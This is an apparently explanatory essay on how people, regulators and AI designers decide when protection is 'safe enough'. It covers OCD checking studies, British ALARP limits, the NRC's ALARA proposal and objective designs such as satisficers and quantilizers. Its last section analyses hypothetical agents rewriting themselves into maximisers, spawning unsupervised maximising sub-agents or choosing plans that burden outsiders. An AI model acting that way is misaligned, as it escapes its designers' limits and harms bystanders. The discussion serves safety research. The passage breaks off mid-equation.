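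When they could wash freely, the patients took much longer than the controls. Their heart measurements then settled to a level similar to the controls', but they still felt less satisfied with the wash. The researchers, who hadn't expected this, compared it to filling the stomach with water, which suppresses hunger only briefly because the body gets no nutrients. If the comparison holds, washing for longer calms patients for a short time but leaves them easy to alarm again. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test.

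A smaller experiment repeated the procedure with 13 patients who compulsively checked things, such as locks, and 15 controls. Washing calmed both groups equally well. The patients' difficulty stopping therefore seems specific to the kind of danger that troubles them.

The same laboratory later devised a parallel test for checking. Hinds, Woody and colleagues (*In the wake of a possible mistake*, 2015) asked people to sort pills, supposedly to try out a new medication system, and then suggested that they might have made mistakes with serious consequences. Everyone had 90 seconds to check their work, then as much time as they wanted. The groups again started at similar levels of wariness. Ninety seconds of checking was ample for the controls, but not for the patients with checking compulsions.

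The task in the pill study is closer to protecting other people than washing one's own hands is, and it extends the result to a second kind of precaution. But the study is not an independent replication, because Szechtman and Woody's group ran all of these experiments. The samples were also too small to support some of the conclusions. The 57 patients in the washing study were split between three materials, about 19 for each, so the lack of a significant difference at the start doesn't show that patients and controls react equally.

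Studies of this size can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not how much of ordinary protection depends on it. The participants faced a single threat for a few minutes and had a precaution within reach that had no downside. A parent deciding whether to move to a safer town has months to think and no single action equivalent to washing one's hands.

### Rival explanations

Taylor, McKay and Abramowitz (2005), in *Is Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder a Disturbance of Security Motivation?*, argued that the disorder is a starting problem, and doubted that one mechanism could explain all its forms. In their reply, Woody and Szechtman conceded that their theory fits hoarding less well than checking, and that it hardly applies to patients who can't get a tune out of their heads. They also noted that a starting problem can be hard to tell from a stopping problem. They cited someone who went back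 three times in one evening to check some equipment, first on foot, then by bus, then by taxi. This could be three separate alarms or one alarm that never ended. They thought constant unease between the trips would point to a stopping problem.

The psychologist Paul Salkovskis instead argues that patients can't stop because they feel responsible for preventing serious harm, and so demand unusually strong evidence before they consider a task finished. He calls this having "elevated evidence requirements". Someone locking a door might normally be content to hear the bolt click, but a patient may also need to see the bolt, push the door, feel completely satisfied and have no remaining doubt.

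Salkovskis, Millar and colleagues (2017) tested this on checking in *The Termination of Checking and the Role of Just Right Feelings*. They interviewed 24 people with checking compulsions, 22 with other anxiety disorders and 26 with neither. Each person described a recent check and rated what had mattered in deciding to stop. The compulsive checkers used more criteria, gave more weight both to what they could see or hear and to how they felt, and found stopping more of an effort. Wahl, Salkovskis and Cotter (2008) had found a similar pattern for washing in *I wash until it feels right*, which compared 38 compulsive washers with 41 other patients and 43 healthy people.

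Feelings of "rightness" were associated with ending a check among the compulsive checkers, but not among the other two groups. This doesn't fit easily with Szechtman and Woody's theory, because if such a feeling normally makes people stop, healthy people should depend on it too. They may do so without noticing, in which case interviews about remembered events would miss it. The researchers also asked compulsive checkers about a time when they felt driven to check, but asked the others about checks such as whether the light was off. Turning off a light may not arouse enough wariness for people to need a feeling of rightness to end it.

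If Salkovskis is right, people judge "enough" by a standard of evidence that gets stricter as the harm gets worse and as they feel more responsible for preventing it. Parents would be among the people with the strictest standards, because a child's death is about as bad as harms get and few people feel more responsible than a parent.

Repeated checking can also make the standard harder to meet. Salkovskis and colleagues describe experiments in which van den Hout and Kindt asked healthy volunteers to check a virtual stove repeatedly. The volunteers' memories of the last check stayed accurate but became less vivid, and the volunteers trusted those memories less. Other researchers have found the same with real kitchen stoves and with patients. This finding is better replicated than the washing results, and it means a protector who checks again to feel sure may end up less sure.

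A more recent paper, *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, looked at another possible cause, an exaggerated view of the danger. It compared simulated agents that acted compulsively with agents that did not. To the researchers' surprise, the compulsive agents did not overestimate the size or probability of threats significantly more than the others, though there was a trend in that direction. Simulated agents are weak evidence about people, but the result fits the laboratory finding that patients reacted normally to the nappies at first.

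### When the person who decides does not act

If people stop because they have taken a precaution, those who only order precautions may have trouble stopping. In *A biological security motivation system for potential threats*, Woody and Szechtman (2013) offered the hypothesis that this could happen in government, for other researchers to test. Officials who set security policy usually don't search bags or read records themselves, so they may never get the feeling that normally makes people stop.

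Woody and Szechtman's main example was the court that authorises secret surveillance in the United States. Between 2001 and 2013, its judges approved 20,909 requests to monitor people or search property and refused 10. The pair suggested that everything may come to seem relevant to officials who take no protective action themselves. The figures don't establish this, because agencies may have submitted only the requests they expected the court to approve, and the judges might have reached the same decisions under the legal test whatever they felt.

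They also described the opposite failure, in which an action calms people without making them much safer. After someone tried to blow up an aircraft with a bomb in his shoe, airports began inspecting passengers' shoes. This may have reassured officials and the public, but an attacker can hide the next bomb somewhere else. If people feel reassured because something has been done, they can stop worrying before they are adequately protected.

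Woody and Szechtman thought that people respond readily to sudden, concrete events such as a terrorist attack, even a distant one, and much less to slow, abstract ones such as global warming. They suggested that statistics about a threat would help only if people heard them before becoming alarmed. They cited the journalist Ron Suskind's account of Vice President Dick Cheney's "one-percent doctrine" as an example of reasoning from alarm. Under that doctrine, any chance that a threat is real calls for the same response as a certainty, which is close to the zero tolerance that Huemer thought made lexical priority unworkable.

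In both government examples, outsiders bear the burden of the protection, because innocent people lose some privacy and passengers have to take off their shoes and queue. The theory contains no mechanism by which these burdens would make an official feel that enough had been done. Officials may still hold back because they care about privacy or fear the voters, but those reasons are separate from the protective goal.

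### Asking people what is safe enough

Researchers have also used surveys to ask people directly how much risk they would accept. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The participants rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, and judged how much safer each would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable.

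The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one at which further safety would not be worth what people had to give up for it. People who answer that question are reporting the point at which they would stop making that trade, as the guardian did after four measures. They may still want more safety beyond that point.

The participants generally considered current risks too high. Their judgements of current risk had little systematic relation to an activity's benefits, but they called higher risks acceptable for activities they considered more useful. Other features of a risk, such as whether people take it voluntarily and how much they dread it, also helped predict this trade-off. No single level of risk counted as safe enough for all 30 items. The sample was small and unusually active in public life, so the levels may not hold for other people. The participants also did not have to pay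 for the safety they asked for.

### Paying for zero

In *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) asked shoppers what they would pay for safer household chemicals, such as insecticide. Some questions for parents of young children were about child poisoning. The researchers asked about reducing the risk of each injury from 15 in 10,000 to 10, 5 and zero.

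These steps are equally large, so a shopper who multiplies the harm by its probability should pay about the same for each. The shoppers offered less for the second step than for the first, which looks like the beginning of satiation. But they offered more for the last step, which removed the risk altogether. Many also refused even a small increase in risk in return for a lower price. The questions were hypothetical and about cheap products, and people might behave differently when making real purchases.

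The preference for zero also appears when eliminating one risk prevents fewer cases of cancer overall. In *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste*, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) asked people to rank clean-up plans for two waste sites that caused 8 and 4 cases of cancer a year. Two of the plans would each prevent 6 cases. A third would prevent 5, including all 4 at the smaller site. Although the third plan prevented the fewest cases, 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

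The same preference appears in reverse in insurance, where people dislike protection that falls slightly short of complete. In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) asked people about a policy with a 1% chance of not paying out. People wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept it, although a discount of little more than 1% would normally make up for the expected loss.

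A preference for zero risk can give a protector a stopping point, but only for one danger at a time. A parent can eliminate the risk from household insecticide by not keeping any, and may then feel finished with that danger. But other dangers remain, so the child's total risk of death stays above zero.

It can also make things worse for outsiders. In the guardian example, the child's remaining risk after four measures was worth £125 a year. Suppose that risk comes from traffic, and the guardian would pay twice as much to eliminate it completely. Another speed bump would only halve the risk, so the guardian would pay at most £62.50 for it. Closing the street would eliminate the risk, so the guardian would be willing to pay, or to make the neighbours pay, up to £250.

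Neither the experiments nor the surveys found people comparing the remaining risk with a fixed level and stopping once they were below it. In the laboratory, healthy people stopped after a precaution that felt complete, even though the danger was imaginary. In the surveys, people accepted more risk where they saw more benefit, and paid extra to eliminate a particular danger. A parent who has locked the door and gone to bed may well be right to stop, but feeling finished is poor evidence of how safe the child is, and it doesn't show what the neighbours have had to give up.

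## Safety regulation: tolerable-risk limits in practice

Safety regulators have to decide when a mine owner or a power company may stop adding precautions, and a court may later review their decision. Britain and the United States both combine fixed limits on risk with a duty to keep reducing it. In both countries, the decision to stop usually depends more on a judgement about cost than on the limits.

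### Gross disproportion

British safety law imposes a duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The key case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice of averting it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a precaution only after showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

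ALARP is stricter than the cost-benefit rule that the guardian followed. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a firm must adopt a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, so it may have to pay for a measure that costs more than it is worth. In its extreme examples, spending £1 million is grossly disproportionate to save five employees from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

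The courts have given little guidance on the cases in between. Lord Justice Tucker said in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. In its principles for inspectors, HSE infers that firms should have to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit as the risk rises. It calls this ratio the proportion factor, but has no formula for it and expects firms and inspectors to argue for a figure in each case. A firm's duty does not depend on its ability to pay.

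Most firms never make this calculation. Inspectors usually compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice, which HSE settles in discussion with employers, trade unions and others. A firm that follows good practice covering all its risks generally needs to do no more. The calculation is mainly for new technologies and for industries where an accident could be very serious.

### Three regions of risk

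Numerical limits came later. After a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The Health and Safety Executive responded with the document on nuclear risk that it revised in 1992. It described three tests: whether a risk is so great that society must refuse it altogether, whether it is so small that no further precaution is necessary, and, for anything in between, whether it is as low as practicable. The regulator has since used these figures as guidelines:

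| Region | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | The firm must reduce the risk or stop the activity |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The firm must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | The regulator doesn't usually ask for more |

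The levels are similar to risks people already faced. A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was typical of high-risk groups in industries such as mining, and 1 in a million was the general risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The stricter limit for the public reflects the observation that people want the risks others impose on them to be far lower than the risks they choose.

The upper limit on risk sets a minimum level of protection. A firm whose workers face a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 has met the limit but still has a duty to reduce the risk. This is why the Executive used the word "tolerable". Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is".

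Only the cost test and the broadly acceptable level ease the pressure on a firm to keep reducing risk, and the broadly acceptable level eases it only partly. The statutory duty itself has no lower risk limit, so a firm may still have to adopt a very cheap measure when the risk is below 1 in a million.

The point at which a firm may stop reducing risk also changes over time. HSE expects firms to review new methods of control from time to time, though it says ALARP does not mean raising standards continually. A measure that was too expensive ten years ago may now be reasonably practicable. HSE also accepts weaker controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought. A few cautious firms can't raise the standard for everyone, because inspectors are not allowed to enforce those firms' practices until HSE has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice.

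### The guardian under the British rules

Suppose the guardian had the duties of a British employer and the child counted as a member of the public. With a starting risk of 1 in 1,000, the guardian must add four measures to get below 1 in 10,000, after which the cost test applies. As before, the table uses a cost of £100 a year for each measure and a value of £2 million for avoiding the child's death.

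| Measure | Yearly risk afterwards | Worth | Cost divided by worth | Required if the factor is 3? | Required if the factor is 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16,000 | £125 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 1 in 32,000 | £62.50 | 1.6 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 1 in 64,000 | £31.25 | 3.2 | no | yes |
| 7 | 1 in 128,000 | £15.63 | 6.4 | no | yes |
| 8 | 1 in 256,000 | £7.81 | 12.8 | no | no |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024,000 | £1.95 | 51.2 | no | no |

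A guardian who weighs costs and benefits equally stops after four measures. Under a gross disproportion test, the guardian stops after five measures if the factor is 3 and after seven if it is 10. Both fall well short of the ten measures needed to reach the broadly acceptable level.

The upper limit affects the outcome only when protection is expensive. If each measure cost £500, a guardian willing to spend up to three times what a measure is worth would, without the limit, stop after three measures, at a risk of 1 in 8,000. The limit requires a fourth, even though it costs four times what it is worth.

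These results depend on judging each measure separately, and HSE's principles are ambiguous on this. They direct firms to compare each option with the present situation, then choose the option or combination that leaves the lowest risk without grossly disproportionate cost. If a guardian who has done nothing so far considers ten measures as one package, the package costs £1,000 and is worth almost £2,000, so the guardian has to buy it, although the tenth measure alone would cost 51 times its worth. With a factor of 3, even a package of 59 measures would pass the test. On this reading, the cost test hardly restrains the guardian, who stops at ten because the risk has reached the broadly acceptable level. But HSE also tells its staff that they can require an additional barrier only if its cost isn't grossly disproportionate, which suggests that each measure has to pass the test separately.

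### Counting what other people bear

HSE's principles cover safety measures that move danger from one person to another. If the hazard stays the same, the firm subtracts the new risk from the measure's benefit. HSE's example is a fan that removes fumes from a workplace by pumping them outside, where the public breathes them. The firm subtracts the added risk to the public from the benefit to its employees.

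In the guardian's case, closing the street as a fifth measure would cut the child's yearly risk by about 31 in a million. If the diverted lorries added a risk of 10 in a million for a child on the next street, the net reduction would be 21 in a million, worth about £42. At £100, the closure would still cost less than three times that. But if the diversion added 40 in a million, the closure would increase the total risk, and the guardian could not justify it.

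If a safety measure creates a different hazard, the employer must deal with that hazard separately. For example, builders can shield pedestrians below a scaffold with protective fans, which are platforms that catch falling objects, but the workers who erect the fans might fall. The employer must reduce the risk to pedestrians to as low as reasonably practicable, then do the same for the workers. If the workers would still face more danger than the pedestrians once both risks are properly controlled, the employer should not put up the fans.

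These rules give a stranger's safety the same weight as that of the person the measure protects, and the protector can't give it less. But they apply only to risks to health and safety. HSE weighs those risks only against the duty-holder's sacrifice, so it leaves out the time and money that outsiders lose.

This matters a great deal when a guardian can pass costs on, but hardly at all when a factory pays for its own machine guards. If the neighbours bear 90% of the cost, the guardian's own sacrifice is £10 a measure. With a factor of 3, the guardian would have to adopt nine measures instead of five, and the neighbours would pay £810 of the £900. A guardian who ignored the neighbours' costs but used a factor of 1 would have stopped at seven. A test meant to limit the burden of protection can therefore increase it when someone else bears the cost.

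In the 1992 document, the Executive left this problem to politics, writing that only public discussion, representative institutions and the law can settle whether society should take on a major risk. The council would hear drivers' objections before closing a real street.

### Limits used as targets

Safety engineers often complain that firms misapply the tolerability figures. A firm may calculate that its risk is just below the upper limit and conclude that it has done enough. It then treats a minimum standard as a target, without asking whether further measures are reasonably practicable.

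Firms can also misapply a limit on a worker's total risk by using it for a single machine or task. A worker who uses ten machines, each with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000, faces about five times the limit even though each machine is within it. This is Huemer's adding-up problem again, and HSE tries to prevent it by telling firms to assess the "full picture" rather than one hazard or one period at a time.

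Some people or places can also face a high risk even when the average is low. HSE therefore has firms assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest a chemical plant. It also warns against ruling out a measure just because it would be too expensive across a whole system, since the measure may be reasonably practicable at the few locations where the danger is greatest.

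### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. For people living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At American death rates, these limits are roughly 0.5 and 2 in a million a year, close to the level Britain treats as broadly acceptable.

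Because the goals are percentages of the background risk, they rise and fall with it. If better cars and hospitals halved the number of other accidental deaths, the goal for reactor accidents would become twice as strict, even though the reactors had not changed.

The law requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, so a plant does not break the law merely by missing one of the goals. A plant that meets both could still fall short of adequate protection in some other respect. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost in deciding what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it considers going further. Adequate protection therefore resembles the British upper limit, except that the NRC has never defined it as a numerical level of risk. The NRC's staff use the goals mainly to judge whether a proposed new requirement would improve safety enough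 to be worth pursuing.

### The dispute over ALARA

American regulators added a duty similar to the British one for radiation. Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories must keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The principle dates from 1971 in the United States and depends on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero. If the model is right, lowering any dose above zero reduces the risk further, and only the word "reasonably" limits how far below the fixed limits operators must go.

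President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 called both the model and ALARA "flawed", as the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both and consider "determinate radiation limits". The administration wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ended his department's use of ALARA, as Camacho (2026) reported in *DOE kills radiation safety standard*.

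In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA from its regulations too, in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. But it declined to declare any dose safe. It found no scientific consensus on a threshold dose for cancer, and cited an analysis concluding that a threshold, if one existed, would be no higher than 1 rem (a unit of radiation dose), well below the yearly limit of 5 rem for workers. It also found no alternative to the linear model that was ready for regulatory use. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) suggests that keeping the model makes the proposal easier to defend in court, because the NRC had reached the same conclusion in a long review that ended in 2021.

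The NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions increase as doses approach the limits. The table gives the main levels. The risks are based on a 5 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer per rem, a figure the NRC uses and describes as probably conservative.

| Yearly dose | Chance that one year's dose eventually causes a fatal cancer | Role of this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 millirem | 1 in 200,000 | Existing constraint on radioactive releases to the air |
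| 25 millirem | 1 in 80,000 | Proposed constraint on releases; cost-benefit analysis of public doses starts here |
| 100 millirem | 1 in 20,000 | Limit for the public; training for workers starts here |
| 500 millirem | 1 in 4,000 | Monitoring of individual workers starts here |
| 5,000 millirem | 1 in 400 | Limit for workers |

Under the planned guidance, a licensee would not have to analyse public doses below 25 millirem a year. That level serves the same purpose as the British broadly acceptable region, though on these figures it carries a yearly risk about 12 times as high. The comparison makes the NRC's threshold look more lenient than it is, because licensees calculate public doses for a hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure, and most neighbours receive much less.

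Above that level, and for workers, the licensee could compare the cost of a precaution with the dose it avoids. The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars, as an example of a reasonable price. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. A shield that would spare ten workers half a rem each is then worth $26,000, and the licensee could reject one that cost slightly more. A British firm would have to show gross disproportion to reject it. In the guardian example, the American test would stop at four measures.

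### Arguments for and against dropping ALARA

The NRC's main complaint is that people have often applied the standards "without a reasonable stopping point". When it refused petitions to abandon ALARA in 2021, it said that licensees need only take reasonable measures, not achieve the lowest possible dose. It still interprets ALARA that way, but now argues that fear of enforcement has turned the principle into an expectation that licensees will use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the gain. As evidence, it reports that licensees differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a dose, and that their benchmarks are generally much higher than its own figure.

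The NRC also argues that excessive caution harms people. It suggests that ALARA, by discouraging nuclear power, may do society more harm than the very low doses would, but it gives no estimate of that harm. This is an argument on behalf of outsiders, who lose the benefits of an activity because a protector keeps reducing risk.

Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, said in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) that there is really no evidence of a negative health effect at the current dose limits. But such evidence would be hard to find even if the linear model were right. About 20% of Americans die of cancer. The NRC calculates that receiving the full public limit every year for 70 years would add 0.35 percentage points to that risk, which a study could easily miss among the effects of smoking and diet. Large studies of radiation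 workers have started to overcome this problem. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), their results so far support a linear relationship between dose and some cancers even at low doses.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, praised the NRC for reaffirming that no radiation dose is safe. But he objected that its proposal would let workers and the public receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money" (The Daily Record, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026). If every dose carries some risk, letting doses rise towards the limit means accepting some extra deaths, so the NRC has to argue that the money would do more good elsewhere.

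But the NRC estimates the savings at only $9.53 million a year for the whole industry. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who agrees that people have "consistently misinterpreted" ALARA, told Nuclear News that workers could cancel out the savings by demanding higher pay for higher doses. Such a small figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA has imposed great economic costs, though the NRC didn't put a value on every benefit. Chairman Ho Nieh expects the main gains to come from new reactors, whose designers would know in advance how much shielding they need.

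The proposal keeps the basic dose limits, as Nieh also stresses, but it adds ways to exceed them. A worker could receive up to twice the yearly limit if the five-year average stayed below it, and a licensee could apply for a higher public limit in a particular case. The worker limit was already high by British standards. On the figures in the table, a worker who received 5 rem in a year would run a 1 in 400 risk, while Britain treats anything above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable. ALARA mattered because it kept actual doses far below that limit, and the NRC acknowledges that the principle has generally led to low doses.

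Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports the graded approach but doubts that it removes subjectivity. She would start monitoring individual workers at 100 millirem a year instead of 500, and she doesn't see how the NRC can allow doses above the yearly limit without considering lifetime exposure. Someone still has to choose the thresholds and the price of a person-rem. The argument for the proposal is that the NRC would make these choices openly and in advance, so plant managers wouldn't have to guess what an inspector considers reasonable. A fixed price would also spare them that guesswork without dropping ALARA, but the NRC concluded that clarifying ALARA would not change established habits.

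In July 2026, McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* reported that the NRC expected to finish the radiation rule "in the coming months". Public comments closed on 31 August. On 3 November, the NRC published a final rule under the same executive order, but that rule concerns hearings in disputed licensing cases (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The NRC appears not to have issued the final radiation rule by then.

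### What a numerical limit needs

A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a firm has met it. Regulators can count deaths from common accidents, but the record is too short to do this for rare ones. By a standard statistical rule, an engineer who wants to be 95% confident that a plant's yearly chance of a serious accident is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 plant-years without one, or 3 million for a limit of 1 in a million. Engineers therefore estimate the chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they can test, and from a model of how those failures combine. The estimate can be no more accurate than the model, and HSE notes that the greatest uncertainties generally concern unlikely events with severe consequences.

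Someone other than the firm also has to check the estimate. The people who set British nuclear policy included industry nominees, but the law barred them from instructing the inspectors about any particular licence. Under the American proposal, a plant that released more than 25 millirem a year could propose a higher constraint for itself, below the public limit of 100, if it calculated that reducing the releases would cost too much. The plant would have a strong interest in reaching that result, so the protection depends on how closely the NRC examines the calculation.

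Everyone must use the same unit as well. British limits apply to one person's risk of death in one year. The American price applies to a dose summed over many people, so it treats a tiny dose to a million people the same as a large dose to a few when the totals are equal. HSE is also concerned about accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A plant could meet a limit on individual risk and still be capable of a disaster that killed thousands.

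Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence have mostly not adopted limits of this kind. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2025 mainly require safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities, for example when it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. They did not cap the yearly probability of a death or a catastrophe. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but sets no maximum probability. The European Union's code of practice of the same year allows developers to use risk estimates in deciding what is acceptable, and leaves the level to them. xAI published a numerical criterion in 2025, that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, but this is a failure rate on a test, and nobody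 has the accident records to convert it into a yearly risk of death.

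## Designs for writing "safe enough" into an agent's objective

An inspector can tell a firm that its precautions are sufficient, but an artificial agent's designers have to build that judgement into its objective, the formula it uses to rank its options. To compare the formulas researchers have proposed, suppose an agent takes over the guardian's job. The child's yearly risk of death again starts at 1 in 1,000, each measure halves it and costs £100 a year, and the designers regard 1 in a million as safe enough. They want the agent to stop after ten measures, which bring the risk to 1 in 1,024,000.

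### Capped utility

An agent's utility is the number it assigns to an outcome. A maximiser chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average weighted by probability. One way to make a maximiser stop is to cap the number. If x is the amount of some good, t is the cap and E means "the expected value of", designers can cap each outcome or cap the average:

- cap on outcomes: E[min(x, t)]
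- cap on the average: min(E[x], t)

A cap can apply to the average across outcomes or to each outcome separately, and a reader's reply to Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) shows how much this choice matters. Suppose an agent's goal is to make paperclips, with a cap of nine. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and otherwise none, yields ten on average. If the cap applies to the average, the gamble gets the highest possible score. If it applies to each outcome, the gamble scores almost nothing, so the agent makes nine paperclips instead.

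A cap on outcomes rules out absurd gambles, but a protective agent still has no stopping point because the cap doesn't limit how certain of a good outcome it tries to become. Let x be 1 if the child survives the year and 0 otherwise, with a cap of 1. The agent's score is then the child's chance of survival, which is 99.9% without any measures and above 99.999% with seven. The seven measures raise the score by about 0.001, but a maximiser with spare resources has a reason to seek that gain, and then to add an eighth measure.

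In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adapted an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagined a broom that maximises the expected value of a score with a fixed upper limit. Even when it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, the broom will fetch more water in case there is a leak, just as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its count.

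A cap on the average does stop the agent. If t is 0.999999, ten measures bring the child's chance of survival above the cap, and an eleventh adds nothing to the score. Because a child either survives the year or doesn't, this cap is a probability threshold. It is less sensible when the good can vary in amount, as years of life do. An agent whose target is 80 years of expected life could meet it by giving the child a drug that is equally likely to kill them at once or extend their life to 160 years.

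### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level. In Armstrong's version, the level applies to expected utility, so an agent with a target of nine paperclips meets it once it is 90% sure of having made ten. This seems to solve the broom's problem unless the satisficer can rewrite its own program, in which case, Armstrong argued, it may turn itself into a maximiser.

Armstrong reasoned that a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one, so creating a maximiser yields at least as much expected utility as creating a satisficer. If the satisficer's original plan is complicated and rewriting itself is easy, becoming a maximiser is the simpler way to reach its target. He concluded that designers should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless the program contains very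 good rules against such tricks.

Several readers objected that a satisficer already at its target has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that staying a satisficer may not be enough to reach the target. Another reader gave the example of Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises the expected total to nine and meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the game starts.

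A satisficer that protects a child can also have a reason to overprotect in easy conditions to make up for hard ones. Suppose its target is an average risk of 1 in a million, and there is an even chance that bad weather will keep the child's risk at 1.5 in a million whatever the agent does. If the agent stops at 1 in a million in good weather, the average is 1.25 in a million. To meet its target, it has to get the risk down to 0.5 in a million when the weather is good.

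Other readers pointed out that Sally doesn't strictly need to rewrite herself, because she could choose a strategy for the whole game in advance. A satisficer that does this keeps its own rule for choosing among strategies that reach the target, but when only the best strategy reaches it, the satisficer acts just as a maximiser would. Another reader argued that Armstrong had created the problem by leaving the agent's contentment out of its utility function, and that an agent whose utility function included it would gain nothing by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a capped utility, and the two agreed that they differed mostly over terminology.

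Armstrong's argument is strongest when the target is hard to reach. An agent that can get to 1 in a million with ten ordinary measures doesn't need to become a different kind of agent, but nothing forbids it from becoming one. Someone replied by asking what a satisficer does when it has two ways of meeting its goal, and by 2015 Armstrong thought this was the real problem. The ten measures satisfy the agent, but so does emptying the neighbourhood of people, and the formula ranks both plans equally. The agent's choice between plans that meet the threshold is undefined until someone adds a rule, such as "take the plan that burdens other people least".

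A satisficer could also reach its target by building a second agent that maximises. One reader noted that the second agent might then keep maximising, unsupervised, after the satisficer had reached its target.

### Chance constraints

Engineers often give an agent some other goal and limit the probability of harm along the way. This is a chance constraint:

maximise E[G(a)] subject to P(harm | a) ≤ ε

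Here a is the agent's plan, G is the other goal and ε is the highest probability of harm that the designers allow. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. It limits the "outage probability", the chance that the total cost of a run exceeds a set amount. This is stricter than limiting the average cost, which could stay low even if a disaster were possible.

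Unlike a plain satisficer, this agent has a reason to prefer one acceptable plan to another. If G is the family's savings and ε is 1 in a million, the agent buys exactly ten measures, the cheapest it can find, and then spends its effort on something else. This is better for outsiders than an agent whose only goal is protection.

But the constraint makes the agent treat the limit as a target, as some firms do with the British tolerability figures. After ten measures the child's risk is 0.977 in a million, so the agent could still raise it by 0.023 in a million for any saving, however small. It wouldn't spend a penny on a seat belt, because it gives no weight to a risk below ε. Barrington's Filtered Maximization avoids this by also counting the harm in G, at a finite value.

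When the risk is above the limit, the constraint works like lexical priority. The agent must reduce the risk to ε however much the neighbours lose, even if G counts their losses in full.

### Quantilizers

MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed limiting how unusual an agent's behaviour can be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper, which appeared at a 2016 workshop. Her design, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people would take in its position and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

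Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the sampling rule. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

Q(a) = D(a) ÷ q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

with an adjustment for an action that straddles the boundary. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. It follows that for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

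E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a) = E_D[c] ÷ q

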